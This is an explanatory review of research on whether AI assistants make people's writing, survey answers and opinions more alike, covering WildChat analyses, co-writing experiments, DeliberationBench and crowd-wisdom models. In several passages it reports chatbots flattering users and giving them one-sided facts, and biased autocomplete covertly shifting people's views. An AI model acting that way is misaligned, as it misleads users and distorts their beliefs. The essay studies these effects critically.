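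The paper also has evidence from peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Detection software classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated, although the rules forbade reviewers from generating them with AI. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the reviews of about 9,000 papers that each had one human and one AI-generated review. The average scores were fairly close (4.13 from people and 4.43 from AI), but the reasons differed more. The AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether other researchers could reproduce the work, and the human reviews were 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. A study that recorded only the scores would miss most of this difference.

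### AI-written survey answers

AI-written answers are a particular problem in surveys, which are the usual way to find out what people believe. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of people on a popular survey platform said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. The most common reason was that they needed help expressing their thoughts (Zulkey, 2024, *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*).

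Zhang and colleagues also compared answers that people wrote before ChatGPT existed with answers from language models. The AI answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when they described social groups. The human answers included more emotional and dehumanizing language. If many people submitted AI answers unchanged, a survey could make a population look more united and more tolerant than it is. But the researchers generated the AI answers themselves, so the comparison does not show how much real participants' answers change when they use AI.

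Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed real participants about drones and recorded when they copied text from the survey and pasted other text in. Of the 199 people who were able to copy and paste, 46 either copied and pasted in a suspicious pattern or admitted to using AI.

On a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data, the suspected AI answers typically mentioned four themes, compared with one for the other answers. But they were also more alike, with an average embedding similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35. Answers cover more but differ less from person to person when an assistant gives everybody the same long list of arguments. On another question, about whom people would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other 153 people.

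Xu and Malkin's comparison has a serious flaw because the two groups came mostly from different recruitment platforms. The published percentages imply that 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 people came from Prolific. In the main Mechanical Turk survey, about 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. Their answers could be alike for that reason as well as because of AI.

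A study of beliefs might find that opinions have converged when more participants have only started to paste in AI answers. Asking people not to use AI may help. On Prolific, the researchers suspected none of the 50 people who got this request of using AI, compared with four of the 50 who took the same survey without it, but these numbers are too small to show that the request made the difference.

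### What people ask about

People usually type questions to an assistant in their own words. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used these questions to look for a feedback loop in which models learn people's views, repeat them to users, and then learn from those users. They argue that if such a loop exists, the ideas in people's messages should become less varied, and each model trained on newer human data should speed this up.

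The data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the users agreed to share their conversations in return for access to the models through a website on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes the collection. The models are long out of date, but few other public collections show what so many people asked over a year.

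Qiu and colleagues used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup", yielding about 5.4 million in total. They then used clustering software to arrange the concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups nearer the trunk. They used another model to pick out the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and called these "value-laden".

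Ordinary entropy would treat "death penalty" and "capital punishment" as no more closely related than "death penalty" and "football". The paper therefore introduces lineage diversity, which uses the tree to take similarity into account. It can be written as

lineage diversity = 1 − log(average of T / t(u, v)) / log T

Here T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, u and v are two concepts drawn at random from people's messages, and t(u, v) is the number of concepts in the smallest branch that contains both. The average is over all such pairs.

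Suppose the tree has 10,000 concepts. If the concepts in every pair are so unrelated that the smallest branch containing both is the whole tree, T/t is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the score is 1. If that branch always has 100 concepts, T/t is 100 and the score is 0.5. If every message mentions the same single concept, t is 1, T/t is 10,000, and the score is 0.

The formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, so a few identical pairs can largely determine the score. Suppose people mention 100 completely unrelated concepts equally often. One random pair in 100 is then the same concept twice. Its ratio is 10,000, which raises the average to about 101. The score is again 0.5, even though the concepts are unrelated. A fall in lineage diversity could therefore mean that people are asking about a narrower range of subjects, or only that a few popular concepts have become more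 popular.

### Results that change with the model and the metric

Qiu and colleagues first checked whether the value-laden concepts in users' messages became less varied over time. The concepts became less varied among GPT-4 users but more varied among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant.

Next, the researchers used a regression kink design to check whether the trend bent downward when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on what people ask change gradually, so a sudden bend at the switch would suggest that the new version caused it. For value-laden concepts, they found a downward bend at all three switches they could test.

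Finally, they followed individual users among the most active 1% and estimated how much the variety of each person's concepts changed after each update. They adjusted for the date, the user's language and several other factors. The estimated change was negative for all six diversity measures, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant.

The table shows some of the results for all six measures. "Unclear" means that the result was not significant at the usual 5% level.

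| Measure of diversity | Trend over time with GPT-3.5 | Bend at the last GPT-3.5 update | Change per update within individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, value-laden concepts | Up | Down | Unclear (p = 0.07) |
| Lineage diversity, all messages | Down | Down | Unclear (p = 0.50) |
| Lineage diversity, without messages that look automated | Up | Unclear (p = 0.15) | Unclear (p = 0.35) |
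| Depth diversity (another score based on the tree), value-laden concepts | Down | Unclear (p = 0.41) | Unclear (p = 0.98) |
| Entropy of topics, value-laden concepts | Unclear (p = 0.09) | Unclear (p = 0.06) | Down (p = 0.035) |
| Jaccard distance between conversations, value-laden concepts | Up | Unclear (p = 0.63) | Down (p = 0.03) |

Different rows of this table show the variety of GPT-3.5 users' messages rising, falling or not clearly changing. Leaving out the messages that looked automated reversed the trend. The two significant results for individual users came from Qiu and colleagues' secondary measures, not from their main one. The GPT-4 results were more consistent across measures, but four months of GPT-4 data are missing.

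The bends in the trend are the most interesting result, but they don't establish a feedback loop. A new version differs from the old one in abilities, style and training data, and any of these could change what people use it for. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence and say they don't yet know why diversity dropped.

The website's users were also unusual. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared them with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and warns that findings from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user. It also cites research in which WildChat users' opening messages became more similar and stable over time. This could be habit, since people who find a phrasing that works have little reason to change it.

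### Why writing and questions are not beliefs

People can put their names to text that does not express their views. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy AI users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote without AI. When an essay about money and happiness is neutral, the writer may be undecided, or the AI may have produced a balanced draft that the writer saw no reason to change.

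Janet Xu, one of the researchers who studied survey answers, distinguishes people who use AI to help put their own opinion into words from people who ask it for a typical opinion and submit that. Both uses can produce equally polished text. The first group's answers may be more alike in style but still express what they think, while the second group's answers are little evidence of their opinions. Researchers can't use any similarity score to tell the two groups apart.

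Questions are usually in people's own words, but they reflect what people need as much as what they believe. Someone may ask about the death penalty because of a school assignment, a news story or a novel they are writing. Lineage diversity depends on which concepts people mention, not on what they think of them. If half of a chatbot's users came to support the death penalty and the other half to oppose it, the score might not change.

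Diversity across all users can also change when no individual's interests have. Suppose 50 people ask a chatbot only about religion and another 50 ask only about politics. If the second group switches to a competitor, the Hill–Shannon diversity of the topics falls from 2 to 1. Following individuals, as Qiu and colleagues did in their last test, prevents this error, but it does not help if people start to use the chatbot for different tasks, such as writing code at work instead of discussing politics at home.

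Experiments on co-writing have found, however, that an assistant whose suggestions express an opinion can shift the writer's views, so some people may come to believe sentences they at first only accepted as suggestions.

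## Do opinions become more alike after people use AI assistants?

An assistant can change many people's minds without making their opinions more alike. Most experiments test for persuasion, a change in people's average opinion. Homogenization is a decrease in the spread of opinions, usually measured by the standard deviation, and a study that compares only averages cannot detect it.

### Shift and spread

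Suppose five parents rate the idea of abolishing homework from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour). Their ratings are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. If each parent becomes 1 point more favourable after talking to an assistant, the average rises to 6, but the standard deviation is still 2 because the parents are as far apart as before.

The parents might instead move part of the way towards the position that the assistant argues for. If x is a parent's rating, A is the assistant's position and a is the fraction of the distance that the parent moves, then

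new rating = x + a(A − x) = (1 − a)x + aA

The term aA is the same for every parent, so it doesn't change the differences between them. The other term multiplies every difference, and therefore the standard deviation, by 1 − a. If the assistant's position is 9 and each parent moves a quarter of the way there, the average again rises to 6, but the standard deviation falls to 1.5.

| What happens to the five parents | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
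|---|---|---|---|
| Before they use the assistant | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Everyone moves up by 1 point | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Everyone moves a quarter of the way to 9 | 3.75, 5.25, 6, 6.75, 8.25 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Everyone's distance from 5 grows by a fifth | 1.4, 3.8, 5, 6.2, 8.6 | 5 | 2.4 |

The average opinion is the same whether the parents all shift equally or converge on the assistant's position. It doesn't change when parents on both sides become more extreme.

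Real people will not all move by the same fraction, and those who strongly disagree with an assistant may ignore it. If only the parents at 6 and 8 respond, and each moves halfway to 9, the standard deviation rises from 2 to 2.35. The parents' opinions are then more spread out, even though the average has moved towards the assistant's position and nobody has moved away from it.

### Writing with a biased assistant

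*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant moved average opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction.

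The effect on the posts was about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice the effect on the opinions people gave in the survey, so a researcher who inferred people's beliefs from their posts would have overestimated how much those beliefs changed.

People who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If accepting suggestions is what changes people's opinions, those furthest from the assistant's position will tend to move least, and the spread of opinions may not shrink. Jakesch and colleagues tested for differences in average opinion, not in spread.

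Two assistants with opposite biases would push their users' opinions slightly apart. If half of a population used the favourable assistant and half used the critical one, and the spread within each half stayed the same, the average opinions of the two halves would differ by about 0.41 standard deviations. This would raise the standard deviation of the whole population by about 2%.

Several of the same researchers published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, some got suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. People who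 got suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted.

The list of arguments had a weaker effect on people's opinions than the suggestions did, but a diversity metric that counts arguments would give the two similar scores.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some with suggestions from GPT-4 that favoured one side. The opinions of people who got suggestions moved towards the AI's side, while those of people who wrote alone did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Mor Naaman,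 one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

Naaman told Science News that AI can homogenize "our words and creativity, but also our thoughts". The experiments are good evidence that a biased assistant influences what people think, but an average shift is weak evidence of homogenization. Suppose people's average opinion started at 3, the assistant argued for 5, and the average moved half a point, a quarter of the distance. The standard deviation would fall by a quarter if each person moved a quarter of the way to 5, but it wouldn't change if each person moved half a point.

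Ratings can become less spread out even when opinions have not become more alike, because rating scales have upper and lower limits. If five people who gave ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale all become more favourable by the same amount, the first four might each move up by 1 point, but the fifth cannot give a higher rating. The standard deviation then falls from 1.41 to 1.17.

An AI's slant can influence people who only read its output. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment on four publicly debated topics, in which some people saw AI-generated summaries among their search results. Their opinions, intentions and support for policies ended up closer to the summary's position than those of people who saw no summary. The effect on opinions was stronger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. This is another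 persuasion effect, so the arithmetic given earlier for persuasion applies here too.

### When nobody tells the assistant which side to take

Williams-Ceci and Jakesch deliberately biased their assistants, but most people use assistants that nobody has told to favour one side of a debate. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied conversations with these ordinary assistants and measured the spread of opinions as well as the average.

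They compared the effect of these conversations with that of deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. The organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again. The changes in their answers are meant to show what the public would think if it had time to consider the matter properly.

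Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Some were about taxes, benefits, voting or energy, and the rest were about how AI chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each of them one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average. The other quarter, the control group, chatted with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

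About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals, counting moves in either direction. Some of this movement is probably inconsistency, since people often answer the same question slightly differently the second time.

Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. This association was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), and there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' influence is broadly beneficial, but they caution that a model might change people's minds differently from a group discussion.

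People's opinions did not become more alike after the conversations. The standard deviation of their ratings rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the original deliberative polls. The rise was statistically significant compared with the same people's earlier ratings, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). Talking to an assistant about politics may have made people's opinions slightly less alike, or the rise may have come from something that affected both groups, such as answering the survey twice. Either way, the rise was small, at less than 4% if the standard deviation started at about 3.

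The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican barely changed after the conversations with AI (a rise of 0.03 points, p = 0.71), whereas it had fallen by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls (p = 0.02).

Deliberation may bring people's opinions closer together because everyone in a group hears the same discussion and each group includes people who disagree. A person alone with a chatbot steers the conversation and may mostly hear about their own concerns. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may also have given people the answers they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

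The six models had very similar effects on opinion. Only one of the 12 topics showed a significant difference between models, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. People did rate the quality of the answers differently. They found DeepSeek's accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and mostly rated GPT-5's lower. If assistants from different companies influence opinions in much the same way, having a choice of assistants does little to keep a population's opinions varied. But in this experiment, the shared influence did not make opinions more alike.

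All six models date from 2025, and each participant had only one conversation. Even so, the experiment is the most direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that a single chat about politics does not make people's opinions noticeably more alike.

### A study of values in which the spread fell

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment that measured people's values, not their opinions on policies. Some participants talked to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and the researchers compared them with a baseline group. The researchers measured the spread of values within each group by the distance between each person's profile of values and the average profile of the others in the group.

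At the second of three measurements, none of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the baseline group. By the third, the spread had fallen by between 7.6% and 22.4% in the chatbot groups and risen by 11.5% in the baseline group. The difference from the baseline group was significant for ChatGPT and Gemini but not for Claude (p = 0.061).

There are two reasons to be cautious about calling this homogenization. First, about half of the difference came from the rise in the baseline group, not from a fall among people who had used a chatbot. Second, the profiles became less varied only in magnitude, meaning how pronounced people's priorities were. Suppose one person rates family 4 points above their own average and wealth 4 points below it, while another rates family 1 point above and wealth 1 point below. If the first person's ratings shrink to 2 points above and below, the two profiles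 become more alike, although both people still rate family above wealth. *Deflecting the Value Compass* concludes that people's profiles did not become more similar in other respects.

The result doesn't contradict DeliberationBench's, because people's values can become less pronounced while their opinions on taxes or voting stay just as far apart.

### Assistants that agree and assistants that argue

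The formula for moving towards the assistant's position assumes that the assistant takes the same position with everyone, but it may adapt to each user. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) measured how much people and chatbots each changed position during a conversation. Compared with people who only read fixed statements, people who talked to a standard chatbot changed their ratings by an extra 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.48). The chatbots changed theirs by an extra 1.2 points, towards the opposite side. The gap between person and chatbot fell from 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot moved.

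The estimate for people is imprecise, and the true effect could be as large as 0.46 points. But if an assistant moves towards each user's opinion, users have little reason to move towards one another's.

A sycophantic assistant, which flatters its users and validates whatever they say, may also make their views more extreme. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked about gun control with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to affirm the person's view in one group and question it in another, and gave it no special instructions in a third. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs.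 The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal health care.

Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them, while the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. If people can choose their assistant, many will therefore choose one that strengthens their existing views.

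In their third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, Rathje and colleagues separated the effect of a chatbot presenting facts that support the user's side from the effect of it praising the user's opinion. The one-sided facts were the main reason that people became more extreme and more certain, while the praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A metric that compares the facts in an answer with the user's existing view could therefore measure something that affects belief, as Sharma and colleagues' early test of an AI search assistant also suggested.

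Opinions can become more extreme without becoming more spread out. When people start on both sides of the middle, moving outwards pushes them apart. But if three parents who rate abolishing homework at 7, 8 and 9 out of 10 all move to 10, their opinions become both more extreme and identical. An agreeable assistant would tend to increase the spread on divisive questions and could reduce it on questions where nearly everyone already leans the same way.

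The evidence on agreeable chatbots is mixed. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which 1,968 people talked to GPT-4. The model could weaken people's attitudes but not strengthen them. GPT-4 is an old model, and the two studies' instructions and topics may have differed in ways that mattered, so these studies don't establish which result applies to current assistants.

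Studies agree more about chatbots that argue against users' views. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had chatbots oppose the most polarized political views of 1,035 people, and those views became less polarized. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found similar effects that lasted at least a month in two trials with 811 and 838 Americans. In the second trial, about immigration, people moved closer to moderate positions after talking to a chatbot. A fixed text and human persuaders with a financial incentive worked about as well as the chatbot.

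When people on both sides move towards the middle, their opinions become more alike. Walter calls this a reduction in polarization, but it is also homogenization when measured by the standard deviation. An assistant can evidently be designed to have this effect, but one that agrees with everyone can push people apart, so AI assistants as a class may have no single effect on the spread of opinion.

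### Simulations of groups

An assistant can also influence someone indirectly, through a friend who uses it. This is hard to study in an experiment, so some researchers simulate it instead.

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, October 2026) reports a simulation of 50,000 group discussions in which language models played both the people and the assistant. Each simulated person had a profile, with features such as age, education and political leaning, and rated one of 50 controversial statements on a five-point scale. Over seven rounds, they exchanged ratings and short explanations with their contacts and, in most versions, with an assistant. Some groups had four very similar people, while others had seven, some of whom were quite different from the rest.

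Grisold and Schneider compared the average final rating in discussions with an assistant to the average in discussions without one. With a neutral assistant, the averages differed by 0.12 points in like-minded groups and 0.07 in mixed ones. They suggest this is because similar people push one another towards extremes, while a neutral assistant pulls them back towards the middle. In mixed groups, other members already pull people towards the middle to some extent.

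Giving the assistant the person's profile had little effect when the assistant was neutral, but a large effect when it was told to agree or disagree. In the mixed groups, an assistant that disagreed moved average ratings by 0.12 points without the profile and 0.21 points with it.

These figures somewhat overstate the assistant's influence. The measure ignores the direction of each difference, so random variation between two sets of discussions would produce a score above 0 even if the assistant had no effect. It also measures another shift in averages. If a neutral assistant moderates many groups of like-minded people, and the groups lean in different directions, they should become more alike, but this is an inference from the explanation, and the scores don't show it.

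Qiu and colleagues, who studied the concepts in people's questions to chatbots, also ran a simulation. The simulated people started with beliefs taken from a Reddit forum where users debate one another's views, and they repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had access to the group's beliefs. The variety of beliefs fell on all four topics, and the groups tended to converge on extreme views. In one run, beliefs that had started in two clusters were extremely concentrated after 200 rounds. How far the groups converged depended on which language model the researchers used.

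In one of the two simulations, a neutral outside assistant made groups more moderate, while in the other, an authority that learned from the group helped it converge on an extreme. This difference is plausible because the second assistant repeats the group's opinions back to it. But language models playing people may not change opinions the way people do. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses to test, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation simplifies how people acquire beliefs.

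### Would small effects add up?

A small effect could become large if people use assistants every day. If each conversation moved people just 5% of the way towards the same position, the standard deviation of their opinions would shrink by 5% each time and halve after about 14 conversations. This assumes that nothing else affects people's opinions, but the news, arguments with relatives and personal experiences do too. On the homework scale, a standard deviation of 2 would stay at 2 if people's opinions also changed independently of each other between conversations, by amounts with a standard deviation of about 0.6.

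In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) expect a strong pull towards uniformity. They argue that language models learn the most common patterns in their training text, which over-represents rich, English-speaking countries, and repeat these patterns to hundreds of millions of people. They also describe the kind of feedback loop between models and users that Qiu and colleagues looked for. Books and schools also spread the same ideas to many people, but readers and pupils have to work through those ideas and adapt them. A language model can supply a complete argument, which leaves its user less of this work.

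Sourati and colleagues have much stronger evidence about what models write than about what people believe. They cite research in which GPT-3.5 answered questionnaires about values and morality 1,000 times. Its answers varied far less than people's and were closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. This is also a reason to distrust simulations in which language models stand in for a varied population. Their main evidence about people's opinions is the co-writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which participants' opinions shifted on average towards the view the assistant was built to favour. Sourati and colleagues note that long-term studies of how people's thinking changes are lacking.

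Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect much less change, at least in politics. Brendan Nyhan also led the Facebook experiment in which more varied feeds had no measurable effect on attitudes. He and his coauthors argue that most people will still see little political news even if they use AI a lot, and that it is hard to change public opinion durably on a large scale. They conclude that AI is more likely to reinforce what people already read and do than to transform how they understand politics. They make an exception for governments that control AI development, which may build their preferred account of events into the technology.

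Walter's results show that one conversation can have a persuasive effect that lasts a month. But participants in an experiment talk about politics because a researcher has asked them to. If people mostly ask assistants for recipes and help with spreadsheets, few will have a persuasive conversation about immigration, so such conversations will have little effect on the population. DeliberationBench also fits the view that assistants leave existing divisions in place, since its conversations changed individual opinions without reducing the spread of opinions or the gap between parties.

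*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* is about political information and persuasion, while Sourati and colleagues are also concerned with how people reason and express themselves. Most of these experiments rely on ratings of policies, which cannot show whether people's reasons have become more alike.

Longer experiments have begun to appear, but they measure outcomes other than whether people's opinions converge. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included a three-week study with a representative sample of Americans. They found that agreeable AI changed how people approached their closest relationships.

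*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month field experiment on ordinary chatbot use. It contrasts two predictions: assistants might moderate people's views, as deliberation does, or reflect those views back and strengthen them. Moderation would tend to reduce the spread of opinion on a divisive question, while reinforcement would tend to increase it. According to the proposal, no field experiment has adequately tested either prediction over a politically meaningful period.

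## When is it a loss if people come to agree?

A fall in opinion dispersion shows that people agree more, but not whether what they agree on is true. Suppose the children at a school do 10 hours of homework a week, and their parents' estimates of the figure vary widely. The standard deviation of those estimates falls to 0 whether an assistant convinces every parent of the correct figure or misleads them all into believing it is 20.

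*Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020) describes an experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola in which people in networks worked on a difficult estimation task and their opinions tended to become less diverse. In centralized networks, where a few people have most of the connections, opinions moved away from the truth. In decentralized networks they moved towards it, which *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) attributes to the most accurate people being the least sensitive to what others thought. An assistant that everyone consults resembles the centre of a centralized network, although it may know far more than a person in that position.

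### How a crowd can get worse while its members improve

The social scientist Scott Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, gives a formula that relates accuracy to disagreement. It is called the diversity prediction theorem:

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (s(i) − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (s(i) − c)²

Here θ is the truth, s(i) is person i's guess, n is the number of people, and c is the average guess. In words, the crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses.

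The table applies it to two parents when the true figure is 10 hours.

| The parents' guesses | Average squared error of the parents | Variance of the guesses | Squared error of the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 14 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 9 and 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 and 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

If the parents start at 6 and 14 and an assistant moves both to 9, each parent's guess is much closer to the truth, but their average is further from it. Whether this is a loss depends on who uses the guesses. The change helps a parent planning the family's evenings but hurts a head teacher who averages the answers to a survey. Nobody would lose anything if the assistant moved both parents to 10.

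Errors do cancel out in practice. Page applies the formula to a competition to guess the weight of an ox, analysed by the statistician Francis Galton. The average squared error of the guesses was 2,956.0 and their variance was 2,955.4, so the squared error of the crowd's average guess was 0.6. A typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, while the average guess was off by less than one. Recommender systems have benefited too. In Netflix's $1 million contest to improve its film recommender by 10%, one team's best single model achieved a 6.8% improvement, while a combination of its 107 models achieved 8.4%.

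The theorem is an identity that holds for any set of guesses, but it does not imply that more diversity makes a crowd more accurate. If the parent who guessed 14 changes to 22, the variance rises from 16 to 64, and the crowd's squared error rises from 0 to 16. The benefit of averaging also depends on squaring the errors, as Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *The Error of Crowds*. If the penalty for a mistake is instead the square root of its size, being slightly wrong is nearly as bad as being very wrong. Two parents who guess 10 and 14 then have an average penalty of 1 (0 for the first and 2 for the second), but their average guess of 12 has a penalty of 1.41. Yudkowsky adds that sharing thoughts and arguing is not like taking averages. A parent who has counted the hours, for instance, can show the others the figures.

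Another formula in Page's slides is more useful for judging the effect of a shared assistant:

expected squared error of the crowd = B² + V/n + C(n − 1)/n

B is the average bias, V is the average variance of each person's errors over many questions, and C is the average covariance, which is high when people tend to make the same mistakes. As the crowd grows, V/n shrinks towards 0, but the term with C does not. A crowd of 100 people with no bias, a V of 16 and independent errors has an expected squared error of 0.16. If an assistant halves V to 8 but raises C to 4, each person becomes more accurate, but the crowd's expected squared error rises to 4.04, about 25 times as much.

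### Solving problems together

When people build on one another's ideas, a weaker member can also help the group past a point where its best member is stuck. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) contains an example in which a problem has four solutions, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The best problem solver can improve the solutions worth 1/4 and 3/4 by one step but cannot improve the one worth 1/2. A weaker colleague can improve only that one. Starting from the worst solution, the two can reach the best by taking turns, while any number of copies of the best solver would stop at 1/2.

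Page (2007) makes the much broader claim in *Making the Difference* that "diversity trumps ability". He argues that a randomly chosen team will almost always beat a team of the best individuals if the problem is hard, everyone is competent, somebody can improve on any imperfect solution, and the teams are fairly large and come from a large pool. *Fatal errors* objects that these conditions already assume most of the conclusion. If somebody can always improve the current solution and nobody ever makes it worse, a team with enough different people is bound to find the best solution. In the original theorem, the random team also almost certainly includes the best individual. A hundred copies of that individual do no better than one, although real experts could divide up the work.

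The objection is convincing, so the theorem is poor evidence that diverse groups usually do better. The small example still shows what people could lose if they all adopted one assistant's approach to a problem.

### Why researchers need to disagree for a while

The philosopher Kevin Zollman argues that research communities need diverse opinions, but only for a time. His example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, probably because it used a stain that shows them poorly. Most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it about thirty years later. The idea was right, and they won a Nobel Prize.

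*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains Zollman's model and tests how widely it applies. Doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, though they do not know the new drug's success rate. In each round, every doctor tries the drug that currently seems better to them 1,000 times, then updates their opinion using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. A run of bad luck with the new drug can lead every doctor to abandon it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that doctors who each heard from only two colleagues settled on the better drug more often than doctors who all heard from one another, but took longer.

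This advantage was fragile. With ten doctors, it was less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the fully connected group chose correctly in 99.12% of simulations and the sparsely connected group in all of them. But the sparsely connected group needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

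Rosenstock and colleagues therefore doubt that researchers should communicate less. They accept Zollman's more general point, because temporary diversity was necessary in all the models they discuss. Communities can preserve this diversity without hiding results, for example if some people keep testing the less popular option or if everyone demands more evidence before settling. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many techniques for improving teamwork work by preserving temporary diversity.

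In the model, it matters that people keep trying different things. If an assistant persuaded every school to keep homework, no school would find out what happens without it, even if many teachers privately had doubts. A survey of opinions would miss this loss. The diversity only needs to be temporary, so a single measurement cannot distinguish a community that has finished testing an idea from one that gave up on it too early.

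### One assistant advising many research teams

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated what happens when scientists share an AI adviser. Each of 100 research teams had to make 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depended on nine others. The AI could advise on ten of the decisions, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to work with patients. In each round, a team either copied its most successful neighbour, changed one decision within its own expertise, or asked the AI. The team kept a change only if its results improved.

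The simplest AI told everyone to copy the ten relevant decisions of the most successful team. This reduced the diversity of the teams' methods by 25% on average. When the two halves of the problem were largely separate, moderate use of the AI still improved the teams' final results. When the halves were more closely connected, its advice made little difference at best, and heavy use harmed results, because what worked for the leading team often did not suit the others.

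Diversity fell most on the separable problems, where the AI helped. On the connected problems, diversity fell less, but results stagnated or got worse. Someone who judged the AI by diversity alone would have been wrong about where it did harm.

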